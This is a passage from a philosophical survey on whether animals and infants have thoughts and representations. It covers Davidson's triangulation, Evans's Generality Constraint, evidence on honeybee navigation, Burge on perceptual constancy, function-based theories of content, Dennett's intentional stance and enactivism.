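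Davidson also used triangulation to explain what makes a thought about one thing rather than another. Suppose Ruth is watching news from the Middle East on television. Ludwig (2020), in *Triangulating on Thought and Norms*, lists some causes of what someone in her position thinks, including the light in front of the screen, the screen, the television station, the events in the Middle East, and ultimately the Big Bang. If Ruth is watching with a friend, and they respond to each other as well as to the television, Davidson suggests that they are thinking about the common cause of their responses. But their responses have many common causes, and the nearest is the light in front of the screen, which neither is thinking about. Ludwig had already concluded in *Triangulation Triangulated* that triangulation gives only "minimal help" with this problem.

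In *Donald Davidson's Triangulation Argument* (2016), written with Robert Myers, Claudine Verheggen defends Davidson by combining the two uses of triangulation. She thinks that nothing settles what a creature's thoughts are about unless the creature has the concept of objectivity, which it can get only by talking to others. Two people who have been picking blackberries might come to a bare bush. One says they picked it yesterday, and the other says they have taken a wrong turn. They have to settle this together, so neither can make an answer right just by accepting it. Verheggen thinks that someone on her own could make an answer right that way, because whatever seemed right to her would be right.

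Ludwig objects that two people can disagree only if they already have thoughts. If we assume the solitary picker has thoughts too, she can find out that she was wrong. For example, she may decide that a bush is new and then notice the oddly shaped rock that stood beside yesterday's bush. Ludwig also thinks the argument is circular. It assumes that something we can specify independently determines what thoughts are about, and Davidson's case for this assumption relies on the claim that thought requires language.

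Ludwig then imagines that Robin, a physical duplicate of an English speaker, comes into existence by chance on a desert island. She builds a shelter, lays out stones to spell "HELP", and would talk fluently to any visitor, although she has never met anyone. The obvious interpretation of her behaviour is that she thinks much what a stranded English speaker would think. But if some bizarre interpretation fits her behaviour equally well, the facts don't settle what she thinks. A second duplicate, Friday, then appears on the other side of the island. His behaviour will have a bizarre interpretation too, and when the two meet and talk, Ludwig expects the bizarre interpretations to fit together as well as the ordinary ones do. So if Robin has no definite thoughts by herself, meeting Friday won't give her any.

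Ludwig says that if Robin does have definite thoughts by herself, Davidson can keep most of his view by requiring only that a believer be *able* to talk to others, whether or not she ever has. This weaker requirement would still exclude Malcolm's dog. But Davidson would need to explain why having beliefs requires being able to talk, and his argument from surprise doesn't explain this.

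## Thoughts built from reusable parts: the Generality Constraint

Davidson denied that Malcolm's dog could believe the cat was up the oak, because the dog has no language. In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), Evans proposed the Generality Constraint, a condition on thought that doesn't mention language. It implies that if the dog can think that the cat is up the oak, it should also be able to think that the cat is under the hedge and that a squirrel is up the oak, provided it can think about hedges and squirrels at all.

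His official statement covers only changes of predicate, but he says elsewhere that the subject of the thought can change too. Grzankowski (2022), in *Generalized generality and non-propositional attitudes*, gives a version that covers both, which comes to this:

> If someone can think that *a* is F, she can think that *b* is F, for every *b* she can think about, and that *a* is G, for every G she has a concept of.

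Ruth's nephew is now three, let's say. He can think about Ruth, Nino and the neighbour's dog Bruno, and he has the concepts of being tired, being hungry and being outside. With these six concepts he should be able to think nine thoughts:

| | Tired | Hungry | Outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ruth** | Ruth is tired | Ruth is hungry | Ruth is outside |
| **Nino** | Nino is tired | Nino is hungry | Nino is outside |
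| **Bruno** | Bruno is tired | Bruno is hungry | Bruno is outside |

He has to be able to entertain these thoughts, as he does when he wonders whether Bruno is hungry, but he doesn't have to believe any of them.

If he manages only seven, what we should say depends partly on what is stopping him. Grzankowski allows that a blow to the head might prevent someone from forming a thought he could otherwise form, or that the thought might be too upsetting. A boy who can't bear to think of Bruno as hungry still has what he needs to form that thought.

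If nothing like that is in his way, the pattern of the gaps matters. If he can think of Ruth as tired, but not of Nino or Bruno, he may have no concept of being tired, only a way of registering a familiar condition of his aunt's. We can still credit him with the six thoughts in the other two columns. Scattered gaps are more awkward. Suppose he can't think that Bruno is tired or that Nino is hungry. To satisfy the constraint, we have to take away a name or a predicate for each gap, which leaves him with at most four of the seven thoughts he seems to have. If we take away Bruno and being hungry, for example, he can still think that Ruth and Nino are tired and that they are outside. But we then have to deny that he thinks Bruno is outside, although he seems to think it without any trouble. This is too harsh, and it's a first sign that the constraint is too strong when we read it strictly.

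On any reading, the Generality Constraint doesn't require the boy to be able to say what he is thinking, give a reason for it, or know that his thoughts have parts. An adult who could defend all his opinions would still fail it if he had memorized them and their defences and could do nothing else with the words.

### Where the structure is

According to Evans, someone who thinks that Ruth is tired and that Nino is tired exercises the same ability twice. He preferred to say that thoughts are structured because they involve several abilities, not because they are composed of several elements.

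Fodor's language of thought hypothesis does concern elements, since it says that thinking involves sentences in the head, with something like words as their parts. Structure in a thinker's abilities doesn't require structure in her inner symbols, or vice versa. In the imaginary language Jumblese, any name can be italicized to represent a thing as red, although no separate word means "red". Grzankowski points out that separate inner words don't guarantee generality. The boy's inner grammar might allow the word for Bruno to combine only with the word for "hungry".

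Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn used a similar idea for a different purpose in "Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture" (1988). They observed that people who understand "John loves the girl" also understand "the girl loves John", and that nobody learns a language as a tourist learns a phrase book, one whole sentence at a time. They called this property systematicity and thought that people's thinking has it too. The best explanation, they argued, is that mental representations have parts that can change places, so the mind is not a connectionist network, in which they thought representations lacked such parts. (Their argument prompted many tests of recombination in neural networks, most recently in language models.)

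Systematicity is an empirical generalisation, whereas Evans's constraint is a condition on having thoughts. If an animal could represent a dog chasing a cat but not a cat chasing a dog, Fodor and Pylyshyn could describe it as a thinker that lacked systematicity, but Evans would have to deny that it was thinking that the dog was chasing the cat.

Evans could still say that something in the animal represented the chase. He says that when someone hears where a sound comes from, her brain represents the speed of sound and the distance between her ears. It doesn't follow that her brain can represent the speed of light, or the distance between anything else. Evans therefore proposed the constraint as a condition on thoughts, not on every state that has content. Grzankowski adds Martin Davies's example of a creature that has a detector for hawks diving on beetles but none for beetles diving on hawks.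 Heck argued in 2007 that states that meet the constraint must have a different kind of content from those that don't. Duhau disputes this conclusion in *Conceptuality and Generality* (2009).

### Strong and weak versions

In *Varieties of the generality constraint*, Clapp and Duhau argue that Evans supplied a template rather than a single principle. Anyone who uses it has to settle what counts as being able to have a thought, what counts as entertaining it, and which recombinations the thinker must be able to form.

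| What has to be settled | A weak reading | A strong reading |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | She could do it in principle, if memory and attention were no obstacle | She can do it now, whatever is in front of her |
| Entertaining | She recognises the combination as well formed | She knows what it would be for it to be true |
| Substitution | She can manage some of the recombinations | She can manage every grammatical one |

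A strong reading in one row is plausible only if the readings in the other two are fairly weak. Probably no human being passes if all three are strong, while almost anything passes if all three are weak.

Clapp and Duhau find the second problem in Fodor and Pylyshyn. When Fodor and Pylyshyn discuss language, they treat understanding a sentence as little more than recognising that it is grammatical, and they consider only rearrangements of the sentence's own words. This is a real requirement on someone learning English, since English has a grammar whether or not she has mastered it. But a language of thought has only the grammar that its owner's competence gives it. Even a creature that thought only in indivisible sentences, as if from a phrase book, would count as systematic, because there would be no rearrangements for it to fail to understand. So we need a more demanding sense of "understanding"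 to infer that thoughts have parts.

### Evans's argument

Evans does use a demanding reading. He holds that anyone who thinks that *a* is F must know what it would be for *a* to be F. Lievers, in *The Structure of Thoughts*, explains that his case for generality rests on a view about how objects differ from one another. Two identical bicycles are different bicycles because they are in different places, and Evans thinks that for every kind of object there is some fundamental difference of this sort. His argument then runs roughly as follows:

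1. To think that *a* is F, a person must know what it would be for *a* to be F.
2. To have the concept of being F is to know what it would be for any suitable object, picked out by what fundamentally distinguishes it, to be F.
3. To be able to think about *a* is to know what it would be for *a* to be one of the objects picked out in this way.
4. So anyone who has the concept and can think about *a* knows what it would be for *a* to be F, whichever *a* and F they are.

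Ruth thinks that her landlord's bicycle is rusty. She knows what it would be for a bicycle in a certain place to be rusty, and what it would be for the bicycle in that place to be her landlord's. Neither piece of knowledge is tied to this thought, so she can use the first to think that Nino's bicycle is rusty and the second to think that her landlord's bicycle has a puncture.

Peacocke objected that this relies on a questionable theory of identity. If the owner of the corner shop moved his business across the road and kept the name, Ruth might not know whether it was still the same shop. Yet she has been thinking about this shop for years without knowing what fundamentally distinguishes one shop from another. Lievers also asks why a claim about the structure of *all* thoughts should depend on how people think about objects.

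### Peacocke's argument

In *A Study of Concepts* (1992), Peacocke tried to get the same result without a theory of identity. He used a concept's semantic value, which is what the concept contributes to the truth or falsity of a thought. The semantic value of the concept of Bruno is the dog himself.

1. Beliefs and other attitudes are relations to contents made up of concepts that the thinker possesses.
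2. To possess a concept is to know what it is for something to be its semantic value.
3. Someone who can think that Ruth is tired therefore knows this about the concept of being tired. He also understands the significance of combining that concept with a way of thinking about someone.
4. If he can think about Bruno as well, he knows what it is for something to be Bruno.
5. So he already knows everything he needs in order to know what it would be for Bruno to be tired.

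This argument works equally well for numbers and moments in time. Lievers complains that it is too abstract, since Peacocke doesn't explain how anyone comes to know what it is for something to be a concept's semantic value. When Peacocke describes the most basic cases, he relies on people's ability to pick out an object by perceiving it, so Lievers thinks perception should have been central to the explanation.

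Step 3 seems to face a more serious difficulty. The boy who could think of Ruth as tired, but of nobody else, is a problem because he can combine two concepts in one case but not in others. Peacocke assumes that anyone who understands the combination once understands it generally. The first premise also explicitly includes the claim that the contents of beliefs are made up of concepts. If thoughts have that structure, Peacocke has a good explanation of why they are general. But someone who doubts that every believer has such thoughts could reject the first premise.

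### Caesar and the prime numbers

Ruth can think that Caesar was bald and that seven is a prime number. On the strict version of the Generality Constraint, she should also be able to think that Caesar is a prime number. To avoid this, Evans said in a footnote that the predicate must be appropriate to the kind of thing the subject is. Peacocke likewise restricts each predicate to a range of objects.

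But this exception requires some way of telling which combinations it covers. If a combination is inappropriate whenever people can't make sense of it, nobody could fail the test, because each failure would show only that the combination was inappropriate. Clapp and Duhau note that Fodor couldn't easily make such an exception, since it seems to need a distinction between truths of meaning and truths of fact, and he rejects that distinction.

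In 2004 Elisabeth Camp argued against any exception to the constraint. Someone who hears that Caesar is a prime number can draw conclusions from it, such as that a Roman general is a prime number. The hearer can also recognize that the claim is absurd, and it's hard to see how they could without understanding it. Grzankowski agrees that there is no good reason to rule such thoughts out.

Whether this saves the strict version depends on what entertaining a thought involves. Ruth understands the sentence about Caesar well enough to reject it and to enjoy the joke. But if entertaining the thought requires knowing what it would be for Caesar to be a prime number, there seems to be nothing for her to know. The same problem arises for less absurd sentences. Clapp and Duhau, adapting an example of Searle's, point out that we know roughly what it would be for Obama to have passed the health care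 bill. If we heard out of the blue that the health care bill passed Obama, none of us would know what would make that true, although we could invent a story in which it was.

Evans conceded that the constraint might be "an ideal" that people's actual thoughts only approximate. This is sensible, but it makes the constraint much less useful for excluding animals, since their thoughts might also approximate the ideal, though less closely.

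### Some thoughts, not all

In *Invertebrate Minds*, Carruthers accepts that people can combine any concept they have with any other, but he attributes this to their ability to *suppose* things rather than to their having thoughts. A child supposes that a banana is a telephone and talks to Grandma on it. Adults suppose that they have taken a different job and work out what would follow. Carruthers thinks that supposition evolved late, because only a creature that already had beliefs and made plans would have any use for it. If so, some creatures had thoughts before any could suppose, and those thoughts need not have been fully general.

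A follower of Evans will reply that whatever those creatures had before they could suppose things wasn't thought. That would be reasonable if only complete generality could show that a creature's thoughts had parts, but Carruthers argues that much less is enough. He requires only that a creature that can think that *a* is F can also think that *b* is F for *some* other *b*, and that *a* is G for *some* other G. Without this, we would have no reason to believe that its state had parts that affected what it did. The boy with seven thoughts easily meets this requirement, and the Caesar example is no problem for it.

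Requiring only "some" recombinations may be too weak, however. In a larger grid, with four names and four predicates, a creature might be able to fill only two separate blocks of four squares. It could think eight of the sixteen thoughts, and each would pass Carruthers's test, but it could never combine a name from one block with a predicate from the other. It isn't obvious whether this is one thinker with gaps or two simple systems in one body. Requiring a reasonable range of recombinations would fall between "some" and "all", although it is hard to say in general what range is reasonable.

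Millikan, in *Knowing What I'm Thinking Of*, gives a reason not to expect a sharp line: a concept is a kind of know-how, and people can know how to do something and still sometimes fail. Suppose I see a woman walking up the street and recognise her as Alice. Later I see Alice in the market, and the next day I hear that the mayor, who is Alice, is in Washington. For Millikan, I have a concept of Alice to the extent that I know how to keep track of the fact that all this is about the same person. Nobody does this perfectly, since people quite often mistake one person for another. On this account, the boy with seven thoughts has a fairly good grasp of six concepts. If he could produce all nine thoughts but never noticed that the Bruno who was outside was the Bruno who was hungry, he would be worse off than he is with seven.

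### A map or a list of routes?

Carruthers thinks that even insects can have thoughts, but he doesn't attribute thought to everything they do. In *Invertebrate concepts confront the generality constraint (and win)* (2009), he describes the female Australian digger wasp, which builds a tower with a bell on top to protect her eggs from a parasite. She uses her own body as a measure and begins the bell once the tower is three body lengths high. Carruthers thinks that perception may guide her building without any thought, even though her measuring might suggest that she has a concept of that height. When an experimenter buries the tower in sand, which makes it useless, she makes no adjustment, and she can't cope with even a minor repair.

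His main evidence concerns honeybees. A forager returning to the dark hive dances in a figure of eight. The angle between the vertical and the line through the middle of the figure corresponds to the angle between the sun and the food, and the number of waggles indicates the distance. Bees can also keep track of where they are by adding up the distances they have flown in each direction.

Whether bees have anything like a map matters to the question of recombination. A bee with a map could combine any starting point it recognised with any destination it remembered, including combinations it had never flown, whereas a bee that had learned only a list of routes would have one instruction for each journey.

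James Gould trained bees to visit a feeder, caught them at the hive, and carried them in a dark box to a new place. If he released them near a prominent landmark, they flew directly to the food. Otherwise they set off on the compass bearing that would have led from the hive to the food. Other researchers had difficulty repeating this result. In 1991 Fred Dyer reported that displaced bees took such short cuts only when they could see landmarks familiar from their usual route, so they could have been navigating by remembered views.

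Randolf Menzel and colleagues released bees at random points far from the hive. The bees got home quickly, although they had never foraged more than a few metres from it. The researchers acknowledged that the bees might have had a map, or might have learned the direction home from each of several landmarks.

A later experiment by Menzel's group provides stronger evidence. The researchers caught bees that were about to fly to a feeder, released them at random places, and tracked them by radar. Each bee first flew the course it would have flown from the hive. It then flew in loops, as if searching, and finally flew straight to the hive, or straight to the feeder and then to the hive. The flights to the feeder matter most, because a bee that had learned only the way home from each landmark couldn't have made them unless it could work out a new direction by combining the way home with the way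 from the hive to the feeder. Carruthers concludes that bees have a map-like memory and can draw inferences from it.

Researchers still disagree about whether bees have a mental map. In 2014 James Cheeseman and colleagues anaesthetised bees for several hours, which made their internal clocks run late, so they misjudged directions from the sun. They still got home about as well as other bees. Allen Cheung and colleagues replied that the bees might have been matching what they saw to remembered views of the skyline. Carruthers also cites Gould's report that bees ignored dances for food in the middle of a lake, and says that Mandyam Srinivasan and colleagues later got the same result by accident. However, Wray and colleagues found in a 2008 experiment that bees did not ignore such dances.

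Bees seem to recombine some information even without a map. A forager can use what it has learned about a place to fly home from it, return to it, or dance about it, and it may be able to fly home after a single visit. The dance can represent many combinations of distance and direction.

### Nectar north of the brood chamber

Bees steer by the sun outside the hive, and by gravity and smell in the dark inside it. Carruthers suggests that a bee might therefore be able to think that there is nectar 200 metres north of the hive, and that the brood chamber is above it, but not that there is nectar 200 metres north of the brood chamber. He uses this example to show that the strong version of the Generality Constraint would probably exclude bees, along with most other animals. He rejects that version, and argues that bees satisfy every version we have good reason to accept.

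Clapp and Duhau think he concedes too much. If a bee has two separate systems of representation, a mixture of the two isn't a well-formed thought in either, so the bee's inability to think it doesn't violate even the strong constraint. But this defence would work for any mind if we divided it into enough compartments. A creature with a thousand detectors, each with its own one-sentence language, would also pass.

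Carruthers's critics regard such compartments as the main problem. *Concepts and the Modularity of Thought* (2010) argues that concepts should combine freely, whatever their subject matter, and that the mind can't meet this requirement if it is made up of many specialised systems, as Carruthers believes. Aguilera Dreyse (2011), in *Do honeybees have concepts?*, accepts that bees perform computations on structured representations but denies that these are concepts, partly because bees don't satisfy the Generality Constraint.

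The two systems in a bee can't be wholly separate, since a dancing bee converts a direction relative to the sun into an angle relative to gravity. But this conversion serves one purpose, and it doesn't show that the bee can think about where the brood chamber is in relation to a field of clover. Although the two sides agree about most of what bees do, they disagree about how much an animal must be able to combine representations from different systems to have a concept.

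Calvo Garzón argues in *On the Cognitive Architecture of Insects and Other Information-Processing Systems* that if ants and bees have minds by Carruthers's standard, so do plants, and he takes this to count against the standard. But Carruthers requires separate belief and desire states, whose parts affect how the states combine to produce action. It would be more surprising to find such states in a plant than to conclude from them that the plant had a mind.

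### Thinking about what isn't there

A creature might recombine its representations freely but only in response to what is in front of it. In "Putting Thoughts to Work" (2009), Camp therefore adds a second condition for having concepts. The creature must be able to entertain many of the thoughts it can form by recombining its abilities, even when it isn't directly confronted with what those thoughts represent. Planning requires this because a creature choosing what to do has to represent situations that don't yet exist. An ape that strips a twig before setting off for a termite mound seems to be thinking about a mound that isn't in front of it.

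Camp requires "many" thoughts, not all, and both of her conditions can hold to a greater or lesser extent. Having concepts is therefore a matter of degree, so we don't have to decide whether seven thoughts out of nine are enough. People have concepts more fully than apes, and apes more fully than bees. Language probably helps a great deal, since people can talk about anything at any time, but Camp doesn't think it is necessary. On this view, "Do bees have concepts?" has no simple answer, and we have to say which combinations bees can manage and what prompts them.

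Bees have some independence from what is in front of them. A forager dances about flowers that may be a kilometre away, and the bees that follow her haven't seen them. But the forager has just come from the flowers, and the others are responding to her dance, so something in the present prompts each of them. The best evidence of greater independence may be Martin Lindauer's observation in the 1950s that some bees danced at night about feeding places they had visited during the day. We don't know whether those bees were considering where to go in the morning.

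## Accounts on which representing requires no explaining

A dog can presumably see the hedge in front of it, even if its ideas don't recombine freely enough to count as thoughts. In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), Tyler Burge argued that representation of the world begins with this kind of perception and requires much less than philosophers had supposed.

Tyler Burge calls his target individual representationalism, the view that someone can represent ordinary physical things only if she can also represent some of the conditions that make this possible. Schwarz, in *Review of Tyler Burge*, quotes this definition and asks what it could mean. Suppose a baby looks at a ball. On Burge's reading, P. F. Strawson thought that the baby could single out the ball only if he had general principles for telling whether it was the same ball as before. Quine required a grasp of plurals, pronouns, identity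 and words like "all" and "some", and Davidson required the concept of belief. On these views, the baby would have to think about sameness, or about how beliefs differ from facts, before he could represent a ball.

According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Burge also criticizes an older group of philosophers. Bertrand Russell, for example, held that people are directly aware only of sense data, such as patches of colour, and represent physical things by constructing descriptions from them. Burge thinks both groups "hyper-intellectualize" perception. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* traces this complaint to a 1975 article.

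### A board at ten metres and at twenty

Burge's argument relies on the science of vision. Suppose a board stands ten metres from Ruth, and someone moves it back to twenty metres. Its image on her retina is now about half as tall, but the board doesn't seem to her to have shrunk. This is size constancy, one of the perceptual constancies, which are capacities to represent something as the same despite large changes in the stimulation that reaches the senses. Another such capacity lets people see a plate as round from the side.

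A smaller board shows why constancy is an achievement:

| Height of the board | Distance | Angle at the eye |
|---|---|---|
| 1 metre | 10 metres | 5.7° |
| 1 metre | 20 metres | 2.9° |
| 0.5 metres | 10 metres | 2.9° |

The last two boards produce images of the same height, so the image's height doesn't determine the board's height. Burge calls this the underdetermination problem. To solve it, the visual system has to combine the angle with other information, such as how fine the ground's texture looks near the board. For small angles, the board's height is roughly proportional to the angle times the distance, so halving the angle and doubling the distance gives the same height.

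If the estimate of distance is wrong, the perceived size will be wrong too. An Ames room has one back corner much farther away than the other, but through a peephole it looks like an ordinary rectangular room. A person standing in the far corner looks tiny because the viewer sees both corners as equally distant.

Ruth doesn't need to know any geometry to see the size of the board. Burge thinks that her visual system doesn't represent the geometrical principles either. It operates in accordance with them, just as the planets move in accordance with Kepler's laws without representing them. (Searle said much the same about the Ponzo lines, but Burge doesn't require the resulting perception to be conscious, or even potentially conscious.) His argument comes to this:

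1. A state represents the world if a good scientific explanation of it has to mention whether it is accurate.
2. Psychologists have to mention accuracy to explain the states that constancies produce.
3. The processes that produce these states are automatic, and the perceiver doesn't have to be able to represent the principles behind them.
4. So a creature can represent the world without being able to represent what makes this possible.

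Burge has a reply to the objection that all this happens in a mechanism inside Ruth and doesn't show that *she* represents anything. He agrees that the processes belong to the mechanism, but he attributes the perception they produce to the whole animal, because it guides what the whole animal does. When a dog sees that a gate is low enough and jumps over it, the dog jumps, not its visual system.

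The first two steps depend on taking psychologists' explanations at face value. In the interview *Anti-Individualism and Perceptual Representation* (Burge and Muñoz-Suárez 2014), Burge says that vision science has been rigorous enough since the 1970s to need no philosophical support. But scientists don't all use the word "representation" as he does. In *Critical notice of Origins of Objectivity*, Coliva (2012) points out that they often apply it to states that, by Burge's standard, can't be accurate or inaccurate. She concludes that he is offering a rational reconstruction of their practice. Springle, in *Perception, Representation, Realism and Function*, goes further and argues that Burge's appeal to science fails to show that perceptions must have accuracy conditions, though it may support another kind of representation.

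### States with a job to do

Other philosophers had already explained representation without requiring creatures to be able to explain their own representations. On function-based theories, a state represents what its function is to indicate or to guide action towards. States have functions in the same sense that hearts do. The heart's function is to pump blood because hearts exist today as a result of earlier hearts pumping blood.

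Fred Dretske held that a brain state represents something when it has the job of indicating that thing. Some state occurs in a puppy's brain whenever its lead comes off the hook. At first this state is only a sign of the lead, as smoke is a sign of fire. But if the puppy happens to run to the door when the state occurs, it gets a walk, and this strengthens the connection between the state and running. The state now makes the dog run *because* it indicated the lead, so indicating the lead has become its job. If the state later occurs when someone picks up keys, it has failed to do its job, and the dog has made a mistake. The dog doesn't have to know any of this to represent the lead.

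Ruth Millikan emphasised how a creature uses the state. Her theory and Dretske's can differ on what a state represents, as in the case of certain marine bacteria. These contain tiny magnets, called magnetosomes, that align them with the earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere the field slopes downwards towards the north, so a bacterium that swims north along it also swims down, away from the oxygen near the surface, which would kill it. A bar magnet held nearby can send it up instead. For Millikan, the alignment represents the direction of water without oxygen, since that is what the bacterium needs, so it misrepresents that direction near the bar magnet. Dretske, who discussed the example in 1986, thought we could also say that the magnetosomes' function is to indicate the direction of the magnetic field, in which case they work correctly even when the magnet sends the bacterium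 to its death. He concluded that only creatures that can learn to recognise the same thing by new signs can clearly misrepresent it.

Burge thinks no theory of this kind can explain accuracy, because such theories measure practical success. He said in the interview with Muñoz-Suárez that a perception's job is "to get something right, not to get something done". An animal that sees predators where there are none might run away so often that it becomes stronger and faster. Its false alarms would be errors, but they would help it survive.

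This shows that an error can be useful, which Dretske and Millikan never denied. They explain a state's function by its history, and the animal has its alarm because predators really were present for enough of the earlier alarms. One useful false alarm doesn't change that. It would be different if such alarms had survived only because the exercise was healthy. A defender of function-based theories would then have to say that they no longer represented predators, if they ever had. Burge would say that they might still represent predators, though almost always wrongly. Which answer seems right depends on whether we can tell what a state is about without appealing to its usefulness. Burge believes that vision science lets us do this.

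### The mouse and the fifth step

Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971) starts with the people who ascribe beliefs rather than the states they ascribe. It describes three ways an opponent could try to predict a chess computer's next move. She could trace the electricity through the circuits (the physical stance), work through the program (the design stance), or ask what the best move would be, given the aims of chess and the information the computer has (the intentional stance). The best chess programs were already too complicated for even their designers to predict by the first two methods, so only the intentional stance worked in practice. An intentional system is anything whose behaviour we can explain and predict by taking this stance.

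If a mouse sees a cat at the left hole and cheese at the right, we expect it to go right, and we credit it with the belief that there is a cat on the left. We could also credit it with the belief that if there is a cat on the left, it had better not go left, or we could suppose that it simply goes right when it sees the cat. Dennett says the prediction is the same either way. But he accepts the moral of Carroll's story about the tortoise, so he denies that *all* of the mouse's rules could be further beliefs. A mouse can therefore follow a rule of inference without representing it.

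Dennett thinks speakers have to answer for what they say. If Ruth asserts that the shop is open, her neighbour can ask for evidence that it is and that she really believes it. But these obligations come from asserting something, and only some intentional systems talk.

His account might seem to make content depend on what an observer finds convenient. In the 1971 paper he said that doubts about whether the chess computer "really" has beliefs were misplaced, because his definition required only that ascribing beliefs to it works. In the lecture *Origins of Perception* (2010; translated into Portuguese by Barcellos, 2026), Burge objects that being a representation is a feature of a state, not of someone's attitude to it. He points out that we can treat almost anything as a representation. We could say that an organism's DNA represents the adult organism more or less accurately, or that a planet's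 position represents its normal orbit.

Dennett can answer that talk of representation gives us no new predictions about planets. It might give none about a mouse either, if we knew enough about the mouse's brain, but without it we would still miss a pattern in the mouse's behavior. Dennett imagines a mouse that has learned to take four steps and press a bar with its nose. If we move the bar an inch farther away, we expect the mouse to take a fifth step, not to poke the air after four, because it is trying to reach the bar. A list of muscle movements wouldn't show what the four steps and the five steps have in common. Dennett later argued that such patterns are real whether or not anyone notices them.

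Dennett also limits what this method can explain. Anyone who calls an event in the brain a "signal" assumes that something in the brain can understand it, which Dennett calls taking out a loan of intelligence. The theorist hasn't explained intelligence at all until she replaces the reader of signals with mechanisms that don't need to understand anything. Replacing the reader is another way to avoid the regress of inner interpreters.

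### Too many representers

Philosophers who connect content with giving reasons have a strong objection to all these accounts, that they count too many things as representations. Saliva helps an animal digest food and flows when food is on the way, so on a simple function-based theory it seems to represent food. On such a theory, a bacterium that swims towards a bar magnet also seems to have made a mistake, though it would be more natural to call it unlucky. Brandom could argue that mistakes differ from bad luck only where there are creatures that can respond to reasons.

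Millikan accepts the consequence about bacteria. In a passage that de Souza Filho quotes, she writes that there is "intentionality here in the sort of way that zero is a number". She means that the bacterium is a limiting case, from which more interesting cases develop. Burge replies that calling the bacterium's alignment a representation explains nothing, because we already know that the magnetic field turns the bacterium and that swimming in that direction is good for it.

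But de Souza Filho points out that a similar objection applies to any theory that explains representation in other terms. Once someone has said what representing consists in, we can always repeat the explanation without the word "represents". Nicholas Shea regards this objection as a dispute about a label. Burge needs to show that representation explains something in the dog's case that it doesn't explain in the bacterium's.

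De Souza Filho tries to identify this difference by requiring that a creature use some constancy mechanism. A single-celled paramecium moves away from light, and its response is tied to that one stimulus. A deer may run from a wolf whether it sees the wolf at dawn or at noon, from the side or from the front. We could accurately describe each chain of causes, from the light on the deer's retina to the movement of its legs, but a list of these descriptions wouldn't show why the deer did the same thing each time. It did so because it represented a wolf. This explanation also lets us predict what the deer will do when a wolf produces a pattern of light that is new to the deer.

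Constancy isn't enough by itself, since a camera with automatic white balance can record a white wall as white both in sunlight and under a yellow lamp. De Souza Filho can exclude the camera because it doesn't use this record to achieve anything. It is less clear that constancy is necessary. Burge thinks constancy is certainly sufficient for perception, but only conjectures that it is necessary. He concludes that smell and taste are mostly not perceptual, and that bees flying fast along a route don't represent anything. Schwarz objects that Burge is stipulating what counts as content. Someone's sense of temperature can surely be wrong about how hot an object is, and biologists do ascribe content to what bees see.

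Salmon are the hardest case. They learn the smell of their home stream before leaving for years in the ocean, and rely partly on that smell to find the stream again. Burge denies that this is perception because, as far as anyone knows, a salmon can't smell direction or distance, so it has to swim about and compare one sample of water with the next. According to the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, however, locating things is only one kind of constancy. The salmon picks out the same smell in constantly changing mixtures and treats it as a sign of a particular stream. That seems to be the sort of thing Burge was looking for, and he may have excluded it because he started with vision. Olin (2016), in *Burge on perception and sensation*, concludes more generally that Burge has not established a distinction between perception and mere sensation.

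Nobody has drawn an uncontroversial line between bacteria and dogs to mark where representing begins. This makes it hard to dismiss the charge that these accounts count too many things as representing, but it doesn't support a requirement to give reasons. We can be unsure whether salmon represent and still have good grounds for saying that dogs do and saliva doesn't.

### Directed at the world without content

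Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin agree that function-based theories don't explain content, but they don't conclude that animals are mere mechanisms. In *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013), they argued that basic minds are directed at the world without representing it. The number of rings in a tree varies with the tree's age, but the rings can't be true or false. Hutto and Myin think a creature's response to such a regularity can't be true or false either, even if the creature evolved to respond that way. A frog that snaps at flies is directed at flies, because catching flies kept earlier frogs alive. But this history doesn't settle whether the frog represents them as flies, as food or as small dark moving things. Hutto and Myin see no need to settle it, since they think the frog doesn't represent them as anything.

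Hutto and Myin hold that content requires shared practices, especially language, in which people make claims and correct one another. On their view, a newborn baby can therefore have intentionality without content, though most philosophers treat the two as inseparable. This contentless intentionality resembles what Brandom calls practical intentionality, but for Hutto and Myin a leopard's directedness doesn't derive from anyone who talks about leopards.

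Size constancy is a problem for this view. Suppose a dog sees a half-metre fence ten metres away as a one-metre fence twenty metres away. It will probably jump too late and too high. The obvious explanation is that the dog misjudged the fence's distance and height. Hutto and Myin can correctly say that the dog responded in a way that usually works and this time didn't, but that doesn't explain why it made these two errors together. They would also have to describe the mechanism that linked the dog's response to the angle the fence subtends at its eye, and Burge would say that this description is about how the mechanism produces accurate and inaccurate estimates.

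The arrival of content needs explaining too. Hutto and Myin have an advantage over Brandom, because on their view a child can attend to things before having any content. But they argued that reliable responses with the right history aren't enough for content, and people who correct one another are also responding reliably, with a history, to one another's behaviour. If such responses can produce truth and falsity among people, it isn't obvious why they could never do so in a frog. Hutto and Myin returned to this problem in *Evolving Enactivism* (2017), where they emphasised that the point of some practices is to keep track of how things are, whether or not this is useful. That may well be the right place to look for the difference between people and frogs, though it comes close to saying that the practices already aim at truth.

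### Did Burge's opponents disagree with him?

Someone who accepts everything Burge says about vision could still hold that thoughts require more. Coliva argues that Evans was in this position, since he never said that a creature must satisfy the Generality Constraint to perceive. She thinks Burge criticises Evans's account of thought as if it were an account of perception.

The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews finds other uncharitable readings in Burge. Strawson used "solipsistic consciousness" for a mind with no use for the distinction between itself and other things. Burge insists that the ordinary meaning of "solipsist" commits Strawson to more than this, but philosophers can define their own terms. Burge also says that Davidson made representing the world depend on actually being interpreted by another speaker. But Davidson described triangulation, at least in its simplest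 form, as coming before language and thought.

The same reviewer still calls Burge's criticism "devastating" overall, which is consistent because several of these philosophers did make claims about perception. Evans said that a state carrying information about an object becomes a perceptual experience only when it serves a system of concepts. Sellars thought that people need language to be aware even of particular things. Davidson recognised nothing between merely discriminating things and having thoughts about them. If Burge is right about constancy, there is something between discrimination and thought, and all three were wrong about it.

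Burge objects much less to their views about belief, and he shares some of them. He holds that beliefs are propositional and belong to creatures that can make general inferences. A perception always picks out some particular thing and attributes a feature to it, as when a dog sees that hedge as green. When we think that cats are mammals, we attribute a feature without picking out a particular thing. Perception can't do this, and Burge takes the ability to do it to be essential to concepts. So his account of vision doesn't conflict with Davidson's claim that a dog can't have a belief about an oak, though he would reject Davidson's reasons for it.

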